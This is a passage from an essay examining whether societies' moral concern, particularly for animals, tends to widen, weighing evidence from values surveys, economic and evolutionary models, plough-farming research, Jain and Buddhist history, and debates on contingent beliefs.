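Concern for animals doesn't require comfort either. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued edicts, carved on rocks and pillars, that protected a long list of species and restricted the slaughter of animals. His subjects were far poorer than people in Denmark today. In 1933 the Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in Europe while it was stripping Jews of their rights. Concern for animals can evidently grow while concern for people shrinks, which counts against any theory in which the two always rise and fall together.

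### What surveys say about richer societies

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found the best-known pattern linking wealth to values, using the World Values Survey, which has covered about a hundred countries since 1981. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) summarises their finding that societies that industrialise and then move into knowledge work tend to shift from traditional to secular values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Inglehart's explanation is that people who grow up taking survival for granted care less about money and order and more about freedom. Their values change little after early adulthood, so a country's values shift slowly as younger generations replace older ones.

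This is decent evidence that wealth makes people more tolerant of other people, though there are rival explanations for the spread of liberal values. It shows almost nothing about concern for animals, because a country's treatment of them doesn't affect its score on the standard index of self-expression values. The index measures whether people trust others, sign petitions, accept homosexuality, feel happy and put freedom ahead of economic security.

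For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues showed 6,665 people at universities a drawing of concentric circles and asked how much moral concern they had for 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants. Each entity scored from 0 (outside the circles) to 3 (at the centre). The average total was about 46 out of a possible 90.

Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries. The scores had a standard deviation of 13.2, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 3 points, and two people from the same country by about 15. Moral circles were smaller among people who trusted others less, thought the social fabric was breaking down or saw a large gap between rich and poor. This fits Buchanan and Powell's theory, although a correlation cannot show whether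 distrust narrows concern.

The 4% figure seems to count against the idea that national wealth determines how far moral concern extends. But students in Lagos and Lisbon may be more alike than Nigerians and Portuguese in general, so the real difference between countries is probably larger. The total score can also hide differences in concern for animals, which make up only two of the ten categories of entities. Kirkland and colleagues cite earlier work that found that some people value human outsiders more than animals and ecosystems, while others do the opposite.

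Wealth affects how many animals people use as well as how they feel about each one. Meat supply per person is about nine times as high in rich countries as in the poorest. If the animals were of the same kinds, meat in a rich country would have to involve about 89% less suffering per kilogram than in one of the poorest to cause no more suffering per person. Laws on cages are an improvement, but few people would say they have reduced suffering by that much.

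### Morris on energy and values

The historian Ian Morris (2020) thinks a society's source of energy largely determines which values succeed there. His *Beute, Ernte, Öl*, the German edition of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), distinguishes three broad kinds of society. Foragers have little to inherit and move often, so they tend to dislike hierarchy. Farmers need much heavy labour and somebody to organise and defend it, so they tend to accept kings, masters and the authority of husbands. Societies that run on coal and oil do best with educated workers and plenty of customers, so they tend to favour equality and dislike violence.

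Farming provides the best evidence that how people get their energy affects their values. People in Egypt, China and Mexico took up farming independently, and all three places ended up with god-like rulers and forced labour. The Aztecs could not have copied these institutions from the pharaohs. There is no comparable evidence for fossil fuels, because industry began in one place and spread along with the ideas of the people who had it.

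Morris's account gives people a reason to respect workers and customers, but no reason to respect hens. Cheap energy has made it easier to keep hens indoors by powering the lights and ventilation in their sheds.

It also raises a problem for the larger claim, because tools that are supposed to widen people's concern for animals might weaken their concern for each other. If people value equality because the economy needs free, educated workers, that reason disappears when machines can do everything those workers did. Forethought makes the same point about advanced AI, arguing that if post-industrial economies favour liberal values, we should not assume that the trend will continue once human labour has no economic value.

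### Trade and mutual gain

The journalist Robert Wright argues in *Nonzero* (2000) that people come to tolerate those they can gain from. For example, he says one reason he doesn't want to bomb Japan is that the Japanese built his minivan. Over history, new technology has let more people play non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can win. Wright thinks this process was very likely to create larger and more interdependent societies, so his view is close to the tendency version of the claim, at least for human beings.

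The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a merchant gains *g* a year from trading with a foreign town, or could rob it once for *R* and never trade with it again. If he values each year's gain at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, trade is worth

*g* + *dg* + *d*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *d*).

With *g* = 4 and *d* = 0.9, trade is worth 40, so he leaves the town alone unless he could steal more than that. A merchant who expects war next year might have a *d* of 0.5. Trade is then worth only 8 to him, and he may well rob the town.

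The farmer doesn't need the ox's cooperation in the way the merchant needs the townspeople's, because the ox can withhold its labour only by falling ill. He therefore has a reason to feed and rest it, but only as far as this profits him. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen suggested that animals do benefit from the arrangement, remarking that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Most pigs would indeed not exist if nobody ate them, but this gives the buyer no reason to care whether a pig has a good life, unless that improves the meat.

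Trade can even make life worse for those who are not partners in it. In the eighteenth century, European merchants bought slaves from West African rulers, and both sides benefited. The slaves were goods in that exchange, as whales were for the soap makers who bought their oil. Wider trade gives people a reason to treat more trading partners well, but it also gives them more buyers for anything they can take from everyone else.

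Mutual gain might still help animals indirectly. Wright argued in *The Evolution of God* (2009) that gains from cooperation encourage people to imagine each other's point of view, and someone used to treating foreigners as people may find it easier to imagine what a pig feels. This is plausible, but it depends on a habit of sympathy extending from people to animals, as Darwin's explanation of kindness to animals also did, and the profit from trade does nothing to maintain that habit.

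### Competition between human societies

If kinder societies grew faster or won more wars, kindness would spread whether or not anyone was persuaded to value it. P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection* quotes the scientist Peter Turchin on how this could happen in western Europe. Kings wanted absolute power, nobles wanted to keep their money, and commoners wanted to avoid taxes and wars, but each had to give something up when a rival state threatened them all. Governments that needed willing soldiers had a reason to include them in politics, and around 1900 Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle".

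The armies of the First World War also needed horses, but they did not depend on the animals' willingness to serve and had to offer them only feed and veterinary care. Some eight million horses, mules and donkeys died in the war.

Competition can also spread ruthlessness. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler asks what happens when one of several peaceful tribes turns aggressive. Its neighbours can withdraw to somewhere remote, be destroyed, be conquered and transformed, or become powerful themselves to resist. In every case the aggressive tribe's way of life spreads, even if all the others would have preferred peace. Even a tribe that withdraws leaves its land to the aggressor. Turchin's states are under the same pressure as Schmookler's tribes. It makes them more cooperative at home but gives them no reason to be kinder to anyone who can't help them fight.

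Concern for animals could make a society stronger or weaker. Singer reported in 1981 that the average American accounted for about 2,000 pounds of grain a year, most of it fed to livestock, and the average Indian for about 450. At those rates, the grain for one American would have fed more than four Indians, so a vegetarian country could support a much larger population on the same fields. But sheep and cattle can live on grassland that will not grow crops, and for two thousand years herders on horseback repeatedly defeated farming states with far more people. The effect seems to depend on the land and the weapons of the time, so competition gives little reason to expect every society to move in the same direction.

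### Selection among civilisations in space

Buhler (2023) extends this reasoning to civilisations that spread through space in his series *What values will control the Future?*. In one post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, he argues that some values lead people to expand more than other values do, and that, all else equal, the people who hold them will end up controlling most of the resources.

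Buhler thinks concern about suffering is especially likely to lose. He imagines two groups that value pleasure, a cautious one that objects to suffering and a reckless one that doesn't mind it at all. Before sending out probes, the cautious group has to ask whether the programs on board might suffer and whether the expansion might start a war, while the reckless group can launch at once. He therefore expects the most expansive civilisations, human or alien, to care rather little about suffering.

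The researcher Carl Shulman had already given a reason to doubt that selection of this kind would be strong. People who want a universe full of happy lives can see that they need territory first, so they can expand as fast as anyone else and create the happy people later. Buhler accepts that this might work for pleasure but not for suffering, because a civilisation that delays acting on its values cannot undo what its probes suffered on the way.

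A delay matters much more between close rivals than between distant ones. Suppose two groups start *d* light-years apart and both travel at nearly the speed of light. If the cautious group sets out more than *d* years after the reckless one, the reckless group reaches it before it has left. Civilisations a million light-years apart could each spend a thousand years thinking about suffering and lose very little. Two groups on the same planet are a fraction of a light-second apart, so the cautious one could lose everything by delaying a few months. Buhler likewise thinks that selection within a civilisation would matter far more than selection between civilisations, unless somebody fixes the civilisation's values in place early on.

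Some commenters doubted even selection within a civilisation. One called it fairly weak because it requires many different groups to compete over a long period. Another asked how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If every route requires programs that suffer, civilisations that refuse to run them will lose to those that do, but if there are many routes, cautious civilisations can take one that involves no suffering.

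There may be no race for territory. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that evolution favours cooperation and that each extra piece of territory is worth less than the last, so advanced civilisations may see no point in colonising entire galaxies. It adds that colonisation cannot stay exponential, because every colony takes up space. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fixed speed fills only eight times the volume in twice the time. But if even one group always wanted more territory and the others stayed at home, that group would get nearly all of it.

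### Whether patient altruists will inherit the future

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that selection will favour altruists, and he expects their values to have more influence in future than they do now. People who care mostly about themselves have little reason to save for a time after their death, whereas those who care about the distant future will invest, and so will the successors they choose.

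If altruists reinvest more of their wealth than other people do, compound growth can eventually give them a large share of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of it, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 4%. After 500 years, they would own about 55% of the total.

But saving rewards patience, and patient people need not be kind. A man who wants his dynasty to rule for a thousand years has as much reason to invest as someone who wants everyone to be happy. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, builds this into a model that biologists use for competing strategies. If *xᵢ* is a group's share of the population and *fᵢ* is the rate at which it spreads, then

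d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average rate for the whole population. A group grows as long as it spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with 1% patient altruists, who spread at a rate of 1.5, and 0.2% fanatics, who spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists rise to just over 20%, because at first nearly everyone they compete with is impatient. Then the fanatics become numerous enough to push the average above 1.5, and the altruists decline.

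Crawford thinks altruists may be better at compromising and at finding out what works, while fanatics recruit well in a crisis and have fewer scruples about seizing power. He concludes that nobody knows enough to be confident about who will win, which seems right.

Savings are also only as safe as the law that protects them. English monasteries built up land for centuries, intending to keep it forever, but Henry VIII closed them all between 1536 and 1540 and took the land.

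Christiano and Buhler agree more than their conclusions suggest. An altruist who wants as many happy people as possible can save, expand and wait, so neither kind of selection disadvantages him much. But one who cares about hens, or about programs that might suffer, will sometimes have to refuse the cheapest method while her rivals use it. So even if patient altruists do eventually predominate, they may be people who never worried much about suffering.

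### Sauer's direction without a goal

Sauer combines several of these causes to argue that moral history has a direction. In his account, each generation copies its rules imperfectly from the last. Some of the changes are random, but others are more likely to survive because they make people better off or help more of them to cooperate. Other societies copy the rules that work, and people move to the places that have them. Improvements accumulate as they do in tool-making, without anyone planning the whole. No god or world spirit guides the process, and it has no final state.

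He gives the example of Magdeburg in Germany. Its medieval laws stopped holding a man responsible for a murder his son had committed, and punished only the murderer. This was fairer and deterred crime better, since a murderer could no longer leave his relatives to share the penalty. Over the next few centuries more than 80 cities copied Magdeburg's laws.

Sauer expects moral concern to extend to animals eventually. As populations grow, societies have to find terms on which more kinds of people can cooperate. Once they see that race and sex are morally arbitrary, he writes, they will recognise that species membership is insignificant too.

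Sauer's own mechanism gives little support to this prediction. He says that human interests are among the main factors in which customs survive, and that animals do not move to another group because it treats them more fairly. Merchants left cities with unjust laws for Magdeburg, but hens cannot leave a crowded farm for a better one, and the crowded farm may even gain customers because its eggs are cheaper. Sauer could reply that moral reforms tend to come together as a coherent set, so people who accept the equality of strangers will find it hard to defend cruelty to pigs. That reply would bring back Singer's escalator, and people could again decline to follow the reasoning to its conclusion.

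It is reasonable to think that human societies tend to widen their moral concern, though nothing guarantees that they will. In a toy model, even a small tendency makes improvement almost certain if the society lasts long enough and nothing stops it from changing. Suppose that in each generation a society has a 52% chance of taking one step forward and a 48% chance of taking one step back. After 100 generations (about 2,500 years), it has a 62% chance of being ahead of where it started. The chance rises to 89% after 1,000 generations and to over 99.99% after 10,000.

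Sauer accepts that societies can get locked into bad arrangements. If a society also has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each generation of getting stuck permanently where it is, perhaps because a government has become too powerful to overthrow, nearly every society gets stuck within 10,000 generations. About 82% end up ahead of where they started and 16% behind. This would support a tendency version of the claim for moral improvement in general, but not the strict version, because the exceptions are too common and are not just societies that a plague destroyed.

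The 52% reflects everything that favours better rules, including pressure from Magdeburg's merchants and Sweden's soldiers. Hens exert no such pressure, so without campaigners or persuasive arguments on their behalf, their figure might be 50%, or lower where cruelty saves money. At 50%, a society is as likely to end up treating hens worse as better, however long it lasts.

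## How contingent modern Western moral views are

A society whose moral views drifted at random would probably still believe it had improved. Its members would judge the past by their own views, and the recent past would usually look better to them than the distant past because views would have had less time to change. People in Western societies therefore cannot easily tell whether concern for animals is a value that most societies would reach or an accident of Western history.

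### Judging the past by its distance from the present

In *Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a character called Obert offers free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as examples of moral progress. Another character, Subhan, objects that if people measure progress only by how much the past differed from the present, even a random walk (a path on which chance decides every step) will look like progress.

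Suppose a society's view of how hard a farmer may drive his ox moves one point up or down a scale each century, depending on a coin toss. Over *n* centuries, the typical change, measured as the square root of the average squared change, is √*n* points. The table shows how far past views typically are from the view people hold today and from the view their ancestors held sixteen centuries ago.

| Centuries ago | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Today |
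|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from today's view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical distance from the ancestors' view | 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |

Although coin tosses decided every change, people today would see sixteen centuries of improvement where their ancestors would have seen decline. The walk on a single question may be less regular, but the average over a few dozen questions would be fairly close to these figures.

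The apparent trend also can't be used to predict the future, because the distance from today's view is already zero and cannot fall further. Yudkowsky jokes that extending the trend would mean predicting a future "even less different from the present than the present". In this example, the typical distance would be back up to 2 within four centuries.

One reply is that modern people don't think they are perfect. Yudkowsky was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, and could easily imagine a later civilisation condemning his own for how it treated them. But he did not think such doubts showed that past changes had been improvements. Before concluding that, he wanted evidence that moral change has a direction even when it isn't judged by present values, and an explanation of how people who lack a moral ideal come to have it.

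In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a way to test whether moral change has a direction. He imagines scoring societies from −1 to +1 on each of 26 values, such as racial equality. If history tends towards a correct score of, say, +0.8 on racial equality, a society that starts at −0.6 should move up towards it, with some setbacks, and a society already near +0.8 should stay there. If values change at random, societies should not tend to stay at any particular score, and different societies should move in opposite directions about as often as in the same one.

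Nobody has carried out this survey, which would need evidence from many cultures over centuries or millennia. The results would also be hard to interpret. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that a random walk can have momentum, so a society that has started moving one way is likely to keep going. Its history would look like steady progress even though its direction was random. Schwitzgebel agreed, and thought it better to compare different societies than to follow one. But societies have copied and conquered each other for most of recorded history, so many of them may have got their momentum from the same source.

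Even if societies' values do tend to change in one direction, the cause might have nothing to do with morality. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with the example of capitalism, which might push every society towards values that suit capitalism, whether or not they are good.

Moral progress can be measured without using agreement with present views as the standard. For example, a historian can count how many kinds of animal the law protects from cruelty, or how many animals people kill for food. The first count has gone up in most countries since 1800, which looks like progress, but so has the second. The historian's own values still influence which count seems more important.

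### Three explanations for the spread of liberal values

Liberal values, such as democracy, civil rights and the equality of women, have spread widely over the last few centuries. In an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill say they think this was an improvement but doubt that it shows where societies will go next. They offer three possible explanations.

One explanation is that liberalism spread in a single wave, and that different values could easily have spread instead. On this view, modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War. It also implies that liberal values could last a long time out of habit, but that a new dominant power with different values could start another wave. Some historians think the campaign against slavery might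 never have started, which would be a smaller example of the same contingency.

Inglehart and Morris offer another explanation, that liberal values suit industrial economies. If they are right, two industrial societies that had never heard of each other should both become fairly liberal. But the trend could stop or reverse if the economy no longer needed free and educated workers.

The remaining explanation is pressure to conform. Countries that trade with each other and want to avoid war have a reason to adopt similar values, or at least to profess them. If trade shrank or powerful countries stopped caring how others behaved, some governments would presumably drop values they had only pretended to hold. But pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation against polygamy,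 and the church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Recent history does not clearly favour any of these explanations. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s, as they were getting rich, which suggests that liberal values suit industrial economies. But both relied on American protection, so they had a reason to conform. Singapore and the Gulf states became rich without becoming very liberal, which counts against any simple link between wealth and liberal values. Industry, world trade and the power of Britain and then America all grew together, so historians cannot observe the effect of any one alone.

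Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that past progress does not lead to continued progress under any of these explanations. This is slightly too strong, because if liberal values suit industrial economies, they should keep spreading as more countries industrialise. But they are right to doubt that concern for animals will keep spreading. It might have spread with liberal values only because the British happened to care about horses, and neither industrial economies nor trading partners have much need for it.

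### Comparisons between living cultures

If Western moral views are unusual today, it is less likely that every society will come to hold them. Psychologists have been slow to find out whether these views are unusual, because they have mostly studied people like their own students. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, cite an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. They call such people WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The experiments on eating meat and denying animals' minds have the same weakness, because they used Australian students and American adults.

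Henrich and colleagues describe several areas in which Westerners are at or near one end of the range. In one set of experiments, people in 15 societies played a game in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player. American adults gave the most on average, nearly twice as much as the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, or the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia. In another version, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the Americans made the second highest offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea.

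People generally offered more if their society depended more on markets or if they belonged to a world religion. This gives some support to the idea that trade teaches people to treat strangers fairly. But some people may have understood the game differently, since sharing money with someone they will never meet is unusual in a small village. The Sursurunga's offers show that generosity to strangers is not only Western.

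Studies of moral reasoning found a sharper difference. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children judge actions by their consequences and later by the rules of their group, and that some people eventually judge by abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A review of studies from 27 countries found this last kind of reasoning in every urban Western sample and in none of the small-scale societies. Education does not fully explain the gap, because staff at Kuwait University scored lower than typical Western adults.

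However, Kohlberg's scale may repeat the mistake that Subhan describes. Henrich and colleagues note that its highest level matches the moral code of most Western constitutions, so people may score low just because they reason differently from modern Westerners. Many people elsewhere also judge actions by whether they fulfil a duty to the community or degrade something holy. A monk who spares an insect because he believes killing would stain his soul might score lower than an American who talks about rights but eats chicken.

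Moral views also vary within Western countries. College-educated Americans explain their moral judgements almost entirely in terms of harm, rights and justice, while other Americans also mention community and holiness. So what people call the modern Western view may be the view of an educated minority in the West.

However, Kirkland and colleagues surveyed university students and found that moral circles differed little between countries. Students in richer, more prosperous or more democratic countries did not have detectably wider circles. If wide concern came mainly from Western history, Western students should have had much wider circles than the others.

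This is useful evidence against the view that wide concern is peculiarly Western, but it has two weaknesses. Rich countries also tend to be democratic, so with 41 samples it is hard to separate the effects of wealth and democracy. The method could also hide differences between countries. Someone who sorts villains, cows and cousins into circles may be comparing them with each other, so two people could sort them identically even if one cared much more about all of them.

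### The plough and beliefs about women

The best evidence that a tool can affect moral views for centuries comes from attitudes towards women. In surveys, 3.6% of respondents in Iceland and 99.6% in Egypt agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, traced part of this variation to the plough.

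They were testing an idea from the economist Ester Boserup. A farmer using a hoe can stop whenever a child needs attention. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes more strength and is dangerous with small children nearby. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children often did. In societies that ploughed, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women at home. Boserup thought that people came to see this arrangement as natural and kept that belief after they stopped farming.

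Alesina and colleagues matched records of ethnic groups' traditional farming methods to modern surveys and figures on women's work. People whose ancestors used the plough held less egalitarian views about women, and the women among them were less likely to have jobs, own firms or take part in politics. The pattern held between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district.

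This could have happened because societies that already kept women at home were quicker to take up the plough. To check, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Climate and soil affected which of these crops people could grow, whatever they thought of women. Groups whose land suited wheat, barley and rye were more likely to have used the plough, and their descendants have less equal views today. However, land that is good for wheat may also have encouraged states and armies, which could have affected women's position in other ways. Alesina and colleagues allowed for many such differences, including political development, but could not allow for all of them.

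They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among children who had grown up in the same country, with the same laws and employers, those whose ancestors had ploughed still held less equal views of men and women. Their parents had evidently passed on a belief suited to ploughing, which the children had never done.

Europe seems to be an exception, since Europeans farmed with ploughs for thousands of years and now treat women fairly equally. Alesina and colleagues reply that people overestimate how equal the West is. In 2000, for example, the United States ranked 50th out of 156 countries for women's share of national political positions. Still, Western views of women changed enormously in the twentieth century, so a belief that came from plough farming can weaken within a few generations.

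The plough's effect partly supports the argument about tools, because it shows that a tool can change what people think is right. But the effect was accidental, and few people today would call it moral progress. It also came through people's work and persisted for generations after that work had gone. The farmer's grandchildren could similarly inherit the belief that animals exist to be used, even if they have never seen an ox in a yoke.

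### Concern for animals before there were machines

Concern for all sentient life is neither modern nor Western in origin. The clearest early example is Jainism, an Indian religion whose best-known teacher, Mahavira, probably lived in the sixth or fifth century BCE. One of its oldest scriptures, the *Acaranga Sutra*, says in Hermann Jacobi's 1884 translation that "all breathing, existing, living, sentient creatures should not be slain". "Sentient" was Jacobi's choice of word, but it fits the text's argument that all living beings find pain unpleasant, just as people do.

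Jains classify beings by how many senses they have. Plants have only touch, worms also have taste, ants add smell, flies add sight, and people and cattle have hearing as well. Monks and nuns try to avoid hurting any of them. Many sweep the ground ahead of them and strain their drinking water to avoid killing small creatures. The rules for other Jains are looser, but some texts discourage even ploughing because it kills animals in the soil, as it would with a tractor.

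Jains in western India also ran shelters for old and sick animals, and a few of these shelters had a room for insects. English and Italian travellers described such places with some astonishment in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The shelters are good but imperfect evidence that Jains included animals in their moral concern. Jains also believe that harming others damages one's own soul, so some people may have been acting for their own benefit.

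Buddhism, which arose in the same part of India at around the same time, also forbids killing living beings. Early monks could eat meat if they had no reason to suspect that someone had killed the animal for them, but later Mahayana texts condemn meat altogether. In China in 517, the Buddhist emperor Wu of Liang ordered that offerings to his ancestors use animals made of dough instead of real ones. Chinese cooks later became expert at imitating meat with wheat gluten and tofu. In these cases people cared about animals before they looked for a substitute, the reverse of the order in premise 3.

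The emperor Ashoka used state power to protect animals. In one edict he says that his kitchens used to kill hundreds of thousands of animals a day (surely an exaggeration), that they now kill two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and that in future they will kill none. Other edicts provide medical treatment for animals, ban the castration of cocks and forbid people to burn chaff with living things in it. On certain holy days people could not castrate bulls or brand oxen. But Ashoka did not ban ploughing with oxen, since his subjects needed to eat. His dynasty fell about fifty years after his death, and later Indian rulers dropped most of his rules.

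Japan restricted meat for more than a thousand years. In 675 the emperor Tenmu, influenced by Buddhism, banned eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens during the farming season. The ban covered animals that pulled ploughs and carried loads but not deer and wild boar, which people hunted, so he may have been protecting farm work as much as animals. Later, many people avoided meat because they thought it made them impure, and they despised the outcasts who handled carcasses. In the late seventeenth century the shogun Tsunayoshi issued a long series of laws protecting dogs and other animals, and taxed townspeople to pay for kennels that held tens of thousands of strays. His successor repealed most of these laws soon after Tsunayoshi died in 1709.

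Japan then did roughly the reverse of what the argument about tools predicts. As machines replaced oxen in the fields, people who no longer needed the animals' labour started eating more beef. When the country began to industrialise, its leaders saw beef as modern and Western, and in 1872 newspapers reported that the emperor had eaten it. Japanese people ate about 5 kilograms of meat each in 1960 and eat more than 30 a year today.

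### What the older traditions mean for the argument

These traditions suggest that wide moral concern can seem natural to people outside the modern West. Jains had it more than two thousand years before Singer, and they have kept it. In a Pew Research Center survey from 2019 and 2020, 92% of Indian Jains said they were vegetarian. The Greek philosopher Empedocles condemned killing animals in the fifth century BCE. In eleventh-century Syria, the poet al-Ma'arri gave up meat, eggs, milk and honey, arguing that bees did not gather honey as a gift for people. Both seem to have arrived independently at views similar to those of the Jains, though al-Ma'arri may have known about Indian ideas.

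But people who converged on vegetarianism did not always agree on the reasons. Empedocles and the Jains both believed in rebirth, and Empedocles warned that a man sacrificing an animal might be killing his own son. Anyone who believed that had reason to spare the animal even if he cared only about people. The Jain argument from pain does not depend on rebirth, so it is better evidence that different societies can reach the same value.

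The traditions weaken the argument about tools just as much. They don't refute it, because the argument is that tools are enough to produce wide concern, not that they are necessary. But if the widest concern in history arose among people who ploughed with oxen, and most mechanised societies still show less, tools are probably not the main cause. Tools that cannot suffer could still make wide concern easier to act on. Ashoka's officials could not have banned the working of oxen without causing a famine, whereas a country full of tractors could.

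India is a partial test of this, because it got tractors after many of its people had come to protect cattle. It shows that a society can refuse to kill animals it no longer needs and still not care enough to feed them. Most Indian states ban the slaughter of cows, and many also protect bulls and oxen to some extent. Farmers with tractors have little use for male calves, but often cannot legally sell them for slaughter. Some animals go to shelters that religious groups and governments help fund. Farmers turn many others loose, and a 2019 government census counted about five million stray cattle. They raid crops, eat plastic and wander onto roads.

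The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in 1966 that Hindus protected cows because farmers depended on them for milk, dung and plough oxen. If he was right, machines would eventually weaken that protection by reducing the need for cows. That would reverse premise 3, since people would stop revering animals they no longer needed. Harris's critics think he underestimated the role of religion, and the laws protecting cows have so far remained in place despite the spread of tractors, but the Japanese case shows that such a reversal can happen.

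### Beings that have left the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the story of an expanding moral circle leaves out what modern people have stopped caring about. Ancient Greeks consulted gods on matters of state and filled temples with gifts for them. Gwern says gods, spirits and sacred places once made up a huge part of the circle, and hardly any remain in it. Some animals lost their protection at the same time. Snakes were sacred in many societies, and Gwern doubts that they are better off as ordinary animals.

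The dead also receive much less moral regard than they once did. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Richard Dawkins reports in *The God Delusion*, which Gwern quotes, that one chaplain and two prayers a year remain. Europeans also dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into brown paint.

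The usual reply is that people have changed their minds about the facts, not about morality. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice. Similarly, someone who stops making offerings to Apollo because he no longer believes in him has not become less kind. If moral concern should go to sentient beings, then no longer extending it to gods and corpses corrects a mistake.

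This is a good reply, but if beings can leave the circle without any change in people's values, they can also enter it that way. A person who always thought that pain matters, and then learns that fish feel it, has not become kinder. People who count every widening as a moral change and every narrowing as a factual correction will find an expanding circle whatever happened. Gwern adds that most people still believe in a god, yet few would stop a profitable building project to protect a sacred place, which suggests that their concern has shrunk faster than their belief.

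Some of Gwern's other examples involve beings that everyone agrees are sentient. In the United States, the Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in prisons and other detention in 2008, and television comedies still included jokes about it. Torture by courts came and went in Europe. It was rare among some northern peoples, spread under the Romans, declined after them and returned when medieval lawyers revived Roman law. Schwitzgebel would expect such reversals if values change at random, though a long cycle could also produce them.

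Infants have mostly gained moral protection. Early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed babies, and killing a baby is now murder almost everywhere. Gwern points out that people who regard a fetus as a human being see abortion as a vast loss to set against this gain. Most abortions happen before the stage at which most scientists think a fetus can feel pain, but many opponents of abortion do not think a fetus's moral status depends on whether it can feel pain, so the disagreement is hard to settle by counting sentient beings.

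People who do not exist yet are another disputed case. According to Forethought's essay, the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had gone on having at least four children each on average. Someone who thinks creating happy people is good could see smaller families as an enormous loss, while most people see them as progress. Gwern asks whether large debts and the use of non-renewable resources mean that people care less about their descendants than they used to, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to tell.

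Billions of farmed animals live in worse conditions than their ancestors did a century ago, but this does not prove that moral concern for them has narrowed. Many farmers in 1900 might have kept their chickens just as badly if they had known how to make it profitable.

Gwern asks whether the moral circle has shifted instead of expanding. For sentient beings alone, it seems more accurate to say that it has expanded unevenly, because most human groups and many animals have more protection than they had in 1700. Declining concern for gods and the dead is not a counterexample if the question is only about sentient life. But it does matter to a forecast, because much of the strongest concern for animals in history was religious. A society that gets better machines and loses its religion may also lose its main reason for not killing cows.

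### Whether a contingent view is less likely to be right

If concern for animals could easily have failed to become popular in the modern West, someone who has that concern might wonder whether to keep it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar worry in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had chosen to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. Most Oxford students of his time came to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that most Harvard students came to reject. Cohen accepted it and thought he had good reasons. But he was fairly sure he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, and he did not think the people there were less clever or had worse arguments.

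Cohen found this disturbing, and thought it applied even more strongly to the religious and political beliefs that people get from their families. He had grown up among communists in Montreal and was still a socialist. He could not see how people justify keeping such beliefs once they know how they got them, though he did not conclude that everyone should give them up.

Roger White was less worried. In his 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…*, he looked for a principle that would explain why learning the cause of a belief should undermine it, and did not find a convincing one. On his account, the history of a belief matters mainly when it reveals something else, such as an unreliable method or disagreement among people who are equally well placed to judge. The fact that someone could easily have believed otherwise is a much weaker reason for doubt. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin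 in 1928 because a stray mould landed on one of his dishes. Doctors could easily have gone decades longer without it, but that is no reason to doubt that it kills bacteria.

The comparison with penicillin is not entirely fair, because an experiment can show whether penicillin works but not whether hens matter morally. People mostly check their moral views against other moral views, which may come from the same upbringing, so these views are more open to doubt.

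White's point can be put in terms of how likely a society is to adopt a view if the view is right, and how likely if it is wrong. If both chances are 30%, a society's holding the view is no evidence for it. If they are 60% and 20%, it is evidence by 3 to 1, even though societies would still miss a correct view 40% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether the process that produced the view responds to good reasons, which a contingent process can do. Even if the process does not, the Jain argument from pain is as strong as before, because learning that few societies have accepted an argument does not weaken it.

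In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, a lecture published in 2000, Bernard Williams compared the rise of liberalism with changes in science. Physicists who believed in Newton's theory could see, by their own standards, why Einstein's was better. Williams thought that liberals had not won the argument with defenders of the old order in this way, because the two sides did not agree on what would count as winning. The change in standards was part of what liberals had achieved, so the history of liberalism does not show that it is right.

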